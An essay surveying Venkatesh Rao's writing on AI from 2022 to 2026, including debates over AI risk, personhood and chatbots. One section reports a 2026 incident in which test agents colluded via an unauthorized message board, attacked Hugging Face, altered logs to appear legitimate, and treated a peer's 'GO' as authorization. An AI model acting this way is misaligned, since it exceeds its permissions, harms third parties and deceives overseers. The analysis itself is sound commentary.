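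Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *The Problem*. They say AI ability has no ceiling at the human level, and point out that in Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Go is a closed game, as Rao says, so it cannot show where the limit is in politics or engineering, but it does show that machines can pass human ability without slowing down at that level. Rao's virus example is also a strange one to reassure people with, since he remarked in the same comment that people are not doing very well against viruses.

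### Copies, hard disks and nuclear reactors

Another critic in the thread thought Rao was overlooking the advantages an AI automatically gets from its speed and its ability to copy itself perfectly. The critic argued that an ordinary person can't take over the US government mainly because they would have to recruit other people without getting arrested, not because they lack intelligence. An AI could copy itself instead. As an example of harm that would take little cleverness, the critic described an AI that encrypts the hard disks of most of the world's computers, using only the methods hackers already use, but faster. The critic offered this as a lower bound on what could go wrong.

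Rao replied that the whole scenario fell within normal engineering risk management, and compared it with learning to handle reactor meltdowns and chemical leaks. The critic answered that humanity survives a meltdown and can write an incident report afterwards, which would be difficult with most computers out of action. The critic added that governments already knew reactors could melt down, but had no comparable understanding of AI.

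By this stage the two were mostly disagreeing about the word "normal". If nuclear weapons are a normal risk, then so is losing most of the world's computers, but then calling a risk normal does not help anyone decide how worried to be or how much to spend on prevention.

ukc10014 had a more useful way of putting the problem. Rao's examples, he pointed out, have little in common. Bridges mostly fall down one at a time, thermostats are simple, and neither contains software that tries to deceive its owner. He thought trading algorithms came closest to AI, because even senior managers often don't understand how their firms make decisions, and because failures spread from one firm to another, as they did in 2008. More importantly, engineers usually get to learn from their failures. If the first badly misaligned system is in use everywhere when it goes wrong, they may not get a second try. So the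 disagreement turns largely on whether AI failures will come early enough, and be small enough, for people to learn from them. Rao takes it for granted that they will.

Rao did not want to pursue the debate with the other side, which he called "largely futile" and about as meaningful as one between creationists and evolutionists. He said he had written the essay only to mark the limits of what interested him. Despite this modest aim, he called the other side's fears nonsense and his own case painfully obvious. His opponent suspected that he had never spoken to an alignment researcher. This was probably unfair, since Rao (2026) says in *EA Safety* that he made friends with many people deep inside the rationalist community over the years.

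### Agents without bodies in 2026

In 2022, ukc10014 asked whether a language model could learn that a worker had died, log on to a florist's website and send suitable flowers to the family. If text is not about the world, the model should get the details wrong. By the summer of 2026, AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks on computers on their own) were completing much harder tasks, including some that no one had asked them to do.

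In *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses*, Rao (2026) discusses a case from July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents' ability to exploit software flaws, and agents it meant to keep apart discovered they could leave messages for one another. Rao relies mainly on an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorized message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They divided up the work and settled on commands such as HOLD and VETO. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances at their assigned task but would help the others.

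None of these agents had a robot body, so Rao could respond in two ways, both of which create difficulties for his 2022 argument. He could say that a computer network is worldlike enough, since it contains other agents and mistakes there have bad consequences. He had already said that a body was only one way to get a worldlike experience, and developers do train such agents by trial and error on computer tasks as well as on text. But then, by his own reasoning, the alignment problem may be coherent after all. Or he could say that the agents had no worldlike experience, in which case a machine does not need one to make plans, cooperate and break into other people's systems.

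Rao's image of a deranged stranger with a brick holds up rather better. According to Rao, the agents convinced themselves that a hidden check would reject correct answers if they had reached them in the wrong way. There was no such check, but they worked hard to make their records look legitimate, even altering logs and transcripts. In 2022 he had said that a mind formed from incoherent data might build a fantastical picture of reality and act dangerously on it. Something like that happened, though these agents were also excellent hackers.

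The critic who wrote about copies was partly right too. METR thought that similar agents working alone probably could not have done some of what these agents achieved together, so even if each agent's abilities level off, a large group can still do more. But false theories spread among the agents along with useful discoveries. One agent had recognized that attacking Hugging Face would cause harm it had no permission to cause, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO", which it took for authorization.

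This is stronger evidence about bodies than about a limit on AI near the human level. Software meets fewer obstacles inside a computer network than anywhere else, so a successful break-in is weak evidence of whether an AI could run a factory or win an election.

It also leaves open how large the risk is. The agents got in through leaked passwords, excessive permissions and shared storage, which are everyday security problems. Rao cites the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who blamed OpenAI for running unusually persistent agents with reduced safeguards on poorly isolated systems. Better ordinary security would probably have prevented much of the damage, as his first premise implies. A single incident cannot show whether such security would also hold against much more capable agents.

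### What Rao said in August 2026

Rao published his analysis on 31 August in the AI-assisted section of the newsletter. He doesn't mention the 2022 essay or its critics, but he addresses the same problem, this time using a real case.

He names two mistakes after fictional characters. James Thurber's Walter Mitty drives past a hospital and imagines he is a world-famous surgeon. In the Mitty effect, a real clue reminds people of a familiar kind of story, and they then mistake details of the story for evidence. Isaac Asimov's robot QT-1 runs a solar power station perfectly while believing that the energy converter is its divine master. In the QT effect, a false explanation produces good results, so nothing forces anyone to correct it.

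Rao finds the Mitty effect both in the agents, which imagined a check, and in the people who wrote about them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the story as the rise and fall of civilizations and compared one agent to Philip of Macedon. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer from the rationalist community, saw long-standing rationalist predictions coming true. Rao accepts many of their parallels, but he objects that any outcome seems to confirm Mowshowitz's theory. Even the agents' false belief could pass as good reasoning, on the grounds that a well-designed test would have included such a check. METR also had difficulty, because the AI agents it used to read the enormous logs often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying.

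He also criticizes the sceptics, whose side he had been on in 2022. He argues that ordinary security flaws do not make the agents' organization ordinary, just as the chemistry of pheromones does not make an ant trail a chemical spill. He finds no proof that the agents invented an ultimate goal of their own, but he says they clearly planned for themselves and, to some degree, appear to have organized themselves.

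This is a considerable change from 2022, when Rao wanted his opponents to establish that there was something it is like to be GPT-3 before they extrapolated from it. In 2026 he judges planning and organization by what the agents did, without considering their experience, much as his LessWrong critics had recommended. He still dislikes loose human words, and would rather say that an agent spent its remaining computing budget on an experiment than that it sacrificed itself for its comrades. But he now says that calling a comparison with humans "anthropomorphism" is not enough of a criticism, because the comparison can start from an accurate description.

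Rao also views precautions more favorably than he did in 2022, when he compared them to a spear that worked on sharks only by accident. He now calls it sensible to isolate test systems strictly, distrust what agents report about themselves and watch for coordination among them. He says rationalist ideas may lead to excellent safety policy even if parts of the theory are wrong. He adds that if the precautions work, that will not prove the theory right.

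Rao now also sees a use for debate, and asks both the rationalists and the security sceptics to say in advance what evidence would count against them. He suggests an experiment in which OpenAI would fix its security mistakes, then give a large population of agents separate, difficult tasks and a safe place to leave messages. If the agents organize themselves again, he writes, "bad security explained the escape but not the swarm." In 2022, he named nothing a future language model might do that would change his own mind.

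Two and a half weeks later, in *EA Safety*, Rao wrote that he and the rationalists used to find each other easy to ignore. He said he now took them seriously because they had become too big and consequential to ignore safely, a reason based on their influence rather than the merit of their arguments.

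## The essays written around and after ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022, when Rao was arguing about robot bodies, AI was still a side topic in his newsletter. In that year's mid-year review, he thought his issues on AI and robotics might eventually make a series, perhaps called Embodied Intelligence, but he had no energy left to plan one. ChatGPT seems to have changed that. On 2 December 2022, two days after OpenAI released it, Rao published *The Dawn of Mediocre Computing* (2022), the first essay in a new series called Mediocre Computing. By his year-end review, he had written a second part and added ten older essays to the series, some of them blog posts about ten years old.

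The newsletter's lists of titles give a rough idea of how much it shifted toward AI between 2022 and 2023. Rao's *Sitemap* for 2022 lists 49 titles, of which five were about AI, robots or mediocre computing, including one index page. His *Sitemap* for 2023 lists 47 titles, two more than the 45 issues he counted, probably because it includes things like a notice about his summer break. Eight of the 47 either mention intelligence, computing or matrix multiplication or belong to the Mediocre Computing series. *Fear of Oozification*, whose main example is AI, brings the total to nine, and *A Whole New Cope* and *The War of Incredulous Stares* probably bring it to eleven. On this count, the share rose from about 10% to between 19% and 23%.

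Rao also kept writing about other subjects. Between *The Physics of Intelligence* in the spring and *Fear of Oozification* later in the year, he published 20 items whose titles did not obviously refer to AI, many of them about storytelling, time or climate.

### Why mediocre, and why crypto

The idea behind the series was older than ChatGPT. In *Survival of the Mediocre Mediocre*, Rao (2018) had argued that people should try to survive among AIs by being more mediocre than them, not smarter. He treated mediocrity as a trait of its own rather than a low grade of intelligence or of any other trait.

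After ChatGPT came out, Rao made the same claim about computers. He said they had finally matched David Brooks, a New York Times columnist, which he thought was much harder than winning at chess. Chess has rules and a winner, he argued, but nobody knows how to run a contest for the best writing, so what matters in writing is being good enough to keep going.

Rao calls fields like this "realish". They have rules that don't cover everything and rewards that nobody can define exactly, and people have made them easier to survive in than the wild. For example, a self-driving car could not last a week in a wilderness, but in a city with charging points and repair shops it might earn enough as a taxi to cover its upkeep. Rao uses "excellent computing" for attempts to beat the best humans in closed games, and "mediocre computing" for attempts to match ordinary humans in realish fields. He thinks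 mediocre computing is harder, partly because of Moravec's paradox, an observation from the 1980s that machines often struggle most with tasks everyone can do. He also likes a story about Alan Turing, who supposedly said loudly in the Bell Labs cafeteria in 1943 that he wanted to build only a mediocre brain, like that of the president of AT&T.

Rao tested the idea by asking ChatGPT to compare machine learning with blockchains, the shared transaction records behind cryptocurrencies. He printed four answers and thought they were close to what he would have written as a first draft. In one, ChatGPT wrote that both technologies are decentralized, and in another that only blockchains are. Rao noticed a couple of glaring errors, which he left for readers to find, but still thought the answers were surprisingly coherent.

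In the second part, *Computing as an Infinite Game* (2022), Rao explains mediocrity as a sensible response to an environment with no fixed limits, where the aim is to stay in the game. He gives a clearer reason in a later podcast interview with Matthew Sheffield, *Why mediocrity seems to be the key to innovation in evolution*. Mammals hear with tiny bones that evolved from spare material in the jaw, which a jaw perfectly optimized for chewing would not have had.

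Rao was right that ordinary competence in messy settings is a bigger achievement than winning at Go. But his definition also allows for a system that matches mediocre humans and then surpasses them. He told Sheffield that nobody fears airplanes will take up philosophy, because they do one thing extremely well, whereas AI's fumbling, humanlike performance suggests broader potential. In the same interview he called himself a huge sceptic about general intelligence, but many of his opponents use that term to mean roughly a machine that is passable at almost everything and has room to improve.

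The case for joining AI to crypto is weaker. Rao starts by observing that enormous numbers of mediocre people make a living from words or from moving money around. He thinks language models are the right way to automate the work with words and blockchains the right way to automate the work with money, and he suspects that the two technologies are "mathematical evil twins". Finding the theory that unites them would be a task on the scale of uniting relativity and quantum mechanics. His sample evidence is that AI can produce fakes while cryptography can prove what is genuine, and that machine learning can find flaws in crypto code. These pairings are useful, but they are the kind of practical overlap he had just said did not interest him. The second part offers a shared principle, that a blockchain extends its history indefinitely and a learning system keeps accumulating memory, but any account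 book also extends its history indefinitely.

Rao soon added robotics and virtual worlds, though *The Mediocre Computing Trilemma* (Rao, 2023) kept AI and crypto as the two poles. He called the series probably his most contrarian uphill battle. Many people doubted that the fields had anything in common, their supporters disliked each other, and he was starting when crypto was at a low and AI at a peak. He asked readers to judge the idea over ten years. He admitted he was "not even mediocre" at computer science, and hoped to annoy better minds into finding the right answers. In his three main AI essays of 2023, crypto is at most one example among others.

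### Persons made of text

In February 2023 Microsoft gave early users access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, could come across as manipulative, paranoid or hurt. Rao had not tried it when he published *Text is All You Need* on 18 February. The title plays on *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the design behind modern language models.

Rao noticed that Sydney upset people more than any chess program had. He thought this was because very few people build their identity on being the best at Go, while billions build theirs on banal opinions about television, pedestrian essays and endless worry about relationships. A computer could now do all of these at the same level.

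Rao concludes that computers have taken away personhood, one more thing people thought was special about themselves. He defines it narrowly as the capacity to "see and be seen". Something is a person if another person cannot help treating it as one, and feels treated as a person in return. The definition is circular, as he says, but it works if everyone can agree on one person to start from. Tom Hanks's character in *Cast Away* talks to a volleyball, but this does not count because at some level he knows he is pretending. Some of Sydney's users apparently could not help treating it as a person.

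Rao's main example is David Suchet, the actor who played Agatha Christie's detective Hercule Poirot on television. Christie turned people she had known into a fairly cartoonish character on the page. Suchet absorbed the text and added some tricks, such as clenching a penny between his buttocks to get the walk right, and viewers forgot they were watching him. Rao thinks a chatbot does the work of both author and actor. Unlike a chatbot, Christie and Suchet had met people in the flesh, but Rao doubts that this matters much, because when he meets people he knows only from their writing, they usually turn out to be who he expected.

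None of this revises Rao's 2022 claim that there is nothing it is like to be GPT-3. His test for personhood concerns how people respond to a machine, and he says outright that personhood requires neither consciousness nor a body. He reserves the word "being" for what text cannot supply, and repeats that the fullest kind of AI would need a body.

Rao did revise his opinion of people. He had assumed there was more to human relationships than this. He had thought that Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, might be an outlier or playing an elaborate joke, but the reactions to Sydney changed his mind. He also gave the machines somewhat more credit. In 2022 he had compared the internet to a junk heap from which a model could get at best a kind of dream, but he now said text was enough for thinking.

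Rao thought text could not produce doubt. He took this idea from René Descartes, whose "I think, therefore I am" had a fuller version that began with "I doubt". To doubt, Rao said, someone must know that words can fail to match the world, and a system that has only words has nothing to compare them with. He thought this explained why Sydney so often became confidently paranoid.

Several readers of Contraptions, as the newsletter is now called, were unconvinced. One said it would be fairly easy to build a model that persuades people it is full of doubt. Rao had already noticed expressions of doubt in the transcripts and thought they felt off, like a colour-blind person describing colours. This answers the objection, but it changes the standard halfway through the essay, because Rao accepts a convincing performance as enough for personhood and then wants to know what is behind the doubt.

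Another reader thought many people were so rarely listened to that almost any attentive reply would make them attached. This points to the main problem with Rao's test, which is that its result depends on the audience as much as on the machine. Sydney was a person to the users who pitied it but not to Rao, who felt no pity for it. He tries to avoid this by letting one person's reaction settle the matter for everyone, but then the loneliest or most credulous user decides. He grants that in the 1960s people were already projecting onto ELIZA, a very simple program that imitated a therapist. If involuntary attachment is the test, personhood may require even less than he thought. The essay explains well why people treat chatbots as persons but does not settle whether they should.

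Rao also used the argument to take a position in the dispute over AI risk. He thought people could either treat digested text as sacred or accept that personhood was never special, and that almost everyone had chosen the first. In his view, accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, were celebrating the arrival of new persons, while the "cult of alignment alarmists" was panicking about hostile ones. He chose the second option and expected the majority to follow, perhaps after a few decades. His account may describe how some people felt, but it misses the concern his critics on LessWrong had raised with him six months earlier about what a system might do, whether or not anyone saw it as a person.

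Bownds (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and personhood*, largely agreed with Rao's essay but thought it suffered from "logorrhea" and needed ruthless editing. A pseudonymous essay, *The AI Is You*, used Rao's essay to argue that AI is analogous to humanity as a whole. Three years later, Rao's home page still listed his essay among the newsletter's most popular posts.

### The swamp and the shoggoth

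Sydney may have frightened people by being ordinary. The next essay, *Fear of Oozification* (2023), gives a more general explanation of why technology frightens people, including those who build it. Rao wrote it after moving to an apartment near a wetland and reading a lot of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft.

Oozification is the process by which systems with large parts and many rules repeatedly give way to systems with smaller parts and fewer rules. Each round opens up more possible futures and leaves fewer certainties. Rao also says the parts become fewer, but he must mean fewer kinds of part, because in one of his examples hundreds of battery cells replace a single car engine.

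AI is his clearest example. A traditional program contains many specific instructions, and programmers measure it in lines of code. A language model is mostly a grid of billions of numbers, which a computer multiplies in much the same way whatever the topic. Rao thinks even the methods for controlling such a model have to be oozy. Developers often train it on people's ratings of its answers, which nudges its behaviour without giving it explicit rules.

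Rao's main example is a popular internet drawing of a language model as a shoggoth wearing a smiley mask. In Lovecraft's stories, shoggoths are huge blobs of protoplasm that an alien race made as labourers and grew clever enough to rebel. Rao asks why people chose this monster from the dozens Lovecraft invented, and answers that it is the ooziest. But he thinks the picture is wrong, and that AI is better thought of as the whole swamp than as one large creature living in it.

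Rao says that people fear losing the certainties their identity rests on, and that the larger the identity, the greater the fear. They respond by trying to turn an unpredictable evolution into orderly progress that leaves them unchanged. He finds the fear strongest in those who preach progress, because change that goes on long enough also changes the person who wanted it. He says he has watched several excellent engineers lose their judgment when a technology became too oozy for them, but he names none of them.

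He sketches four possible futures:

- A stagnant swamp, in which strange things keep appearing but nothing new gets going. Rao would grudgingly accept this.
- A new burst of evolution, perhaps partly biological, which he prefers.
- Frightened over-regulation that gradually shuts technology down, which he would actively resist.
- A sort of trellis that guides the ooze away from dead ends. He calls this "protocolization", and says it should follow the logic of the new evolution instead of human preferences.

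Rao's theory fits too many cases. He says fear of the ooze explains almost everything about the sociology of technology in the past decade, including Silicon Valley's turn to conservative gender roles. When an example seems to contradict the theory, he redescribes it. Shipping containers are much larger than the sacks and crates they replaced, so he says sacks and crates were never proper units. It is hard to think of a technology he could not make fit this way.

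Even if Rao is right about what people fear, he and many of the people he is diagnosing expect a similar outcome, and mostly disagree about whether to resist it. He tells readers that the world will evolve into forms that "eventually destroy everything you cherished as sacred", and jokes that they may turn into grey goo. A reader compared the essay to *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 post from the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, which says that competition will destroy all human values unless something stops it. The reader found Rao's version more realistic and more accepting. Because Rao expects something similar, other people's fear looks less like a symptom. Rao's forecast also fits badly with his 2022 position that AI poses only ordinary engineering risks, since losing everything people value is not an ordinary engineering risk.

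The podcast Made You Think spent a whole episode on the essay and discussed whether people should fear the ooze at all.

### A camera that can act

In *A Camera, Not an Engine* (December 2023), Rao returned to the question of what sort of thing AI is. He had called it artificial time in 2021, but this now seemed off to him. The title reverses that of a book by Donald MacKenzie, who argued that economic theories help to produce the economy they appear to describe. Rao thinks people make the opposite mistake about AI, taking it for an engine that generates text and pictures when it is really an instrument for seeing what is already in the data.

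His main example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which picks up infrared light from real objects. Processing then adds colours that people can see. In the same way, Rao says, a model shows patterns in data too large for anyone to hold in their head. On this view, intelligence is a property of the data rather than the machine, and a model is only about as smart as the data that went into it. He would like to see people train models on other data, such as records of sunspots or ocean currents, and talk to them.

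Rao wants to treat a model's size as a measurement of its data, just as a tape measure's length tells you what it can measure. This doesn't quite work, because developers often train small and large models on the same data.

The title implies that models are not agents, since a camera does not want anything, but Rao barely argues for this. He suggests in an aside that adding an economic theory may be the way to get AI "with agency", so he presumably thought the models of 2023 lacked agency. He also says that calling some future concentration of computing power a superintelligence is like calling a black hole God.

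Unlike a photograph, a model's output can be a command that a computer carries out, which is a problem for the comparison. The data also doesn't always exist in advance. Two years earlier, Rao himself had looked forward to systems that outgrow human data by playing against themselves. Such a system makes its own data by acting, so the quality of the data depends on how good the system already is. It makes little sense to say that the intelligence of such a system was in the data all along.

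Rao eventually saw part of the problem. In *A Camera, Not an Engine II*, published on 20 June 2026, he wrote that an obvious missing piece was an account of AI agents, which at first seem more like engines. He describes an agent as a loop that sees, thinks, acts and then registers the difference between what it expected and what happened. He calls an agent a camera when it sees more than it acts, so that it explores and ends up with more information than it needed to steer itself. An agent that mostly acts is an engine, which works with little feedback and causes harm it may not notice. Rao says engines are always to some degree stupid, malicious or indifferent to consequences.

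This distinction is more useful than the one in 2023, but different. The first essay was about what AI is, while the sequel is about how an agent behaves in a particular setting, so AI can now be an engine. The loop also supplies much of what Rao had said text alone could not. Although he does not make the connection, the Sydney essay held that doubt requires an awareness that words may not match the world, and an agent that checks its expectations against results has at least the beginnings of that awareness.

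He also assumes that an agent that takes in more feedback will act more mindfully. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face the following month are a difficult case for this assumption. They ran experiments, shared what they learned and collected a lot of information, which should make them cameras in his sense, but they used that information to break in.

That October, in *Cognitive Mercantilism* (2026), Rao compared AI panic to the old belief that nations had to hoard gold because wealth was fixed, with intelligence in place of gold. As in 2023, he explained the fear by what frightened people want to keep, but he looked less at their sense of self and more at the privileges of a cognitive elite.
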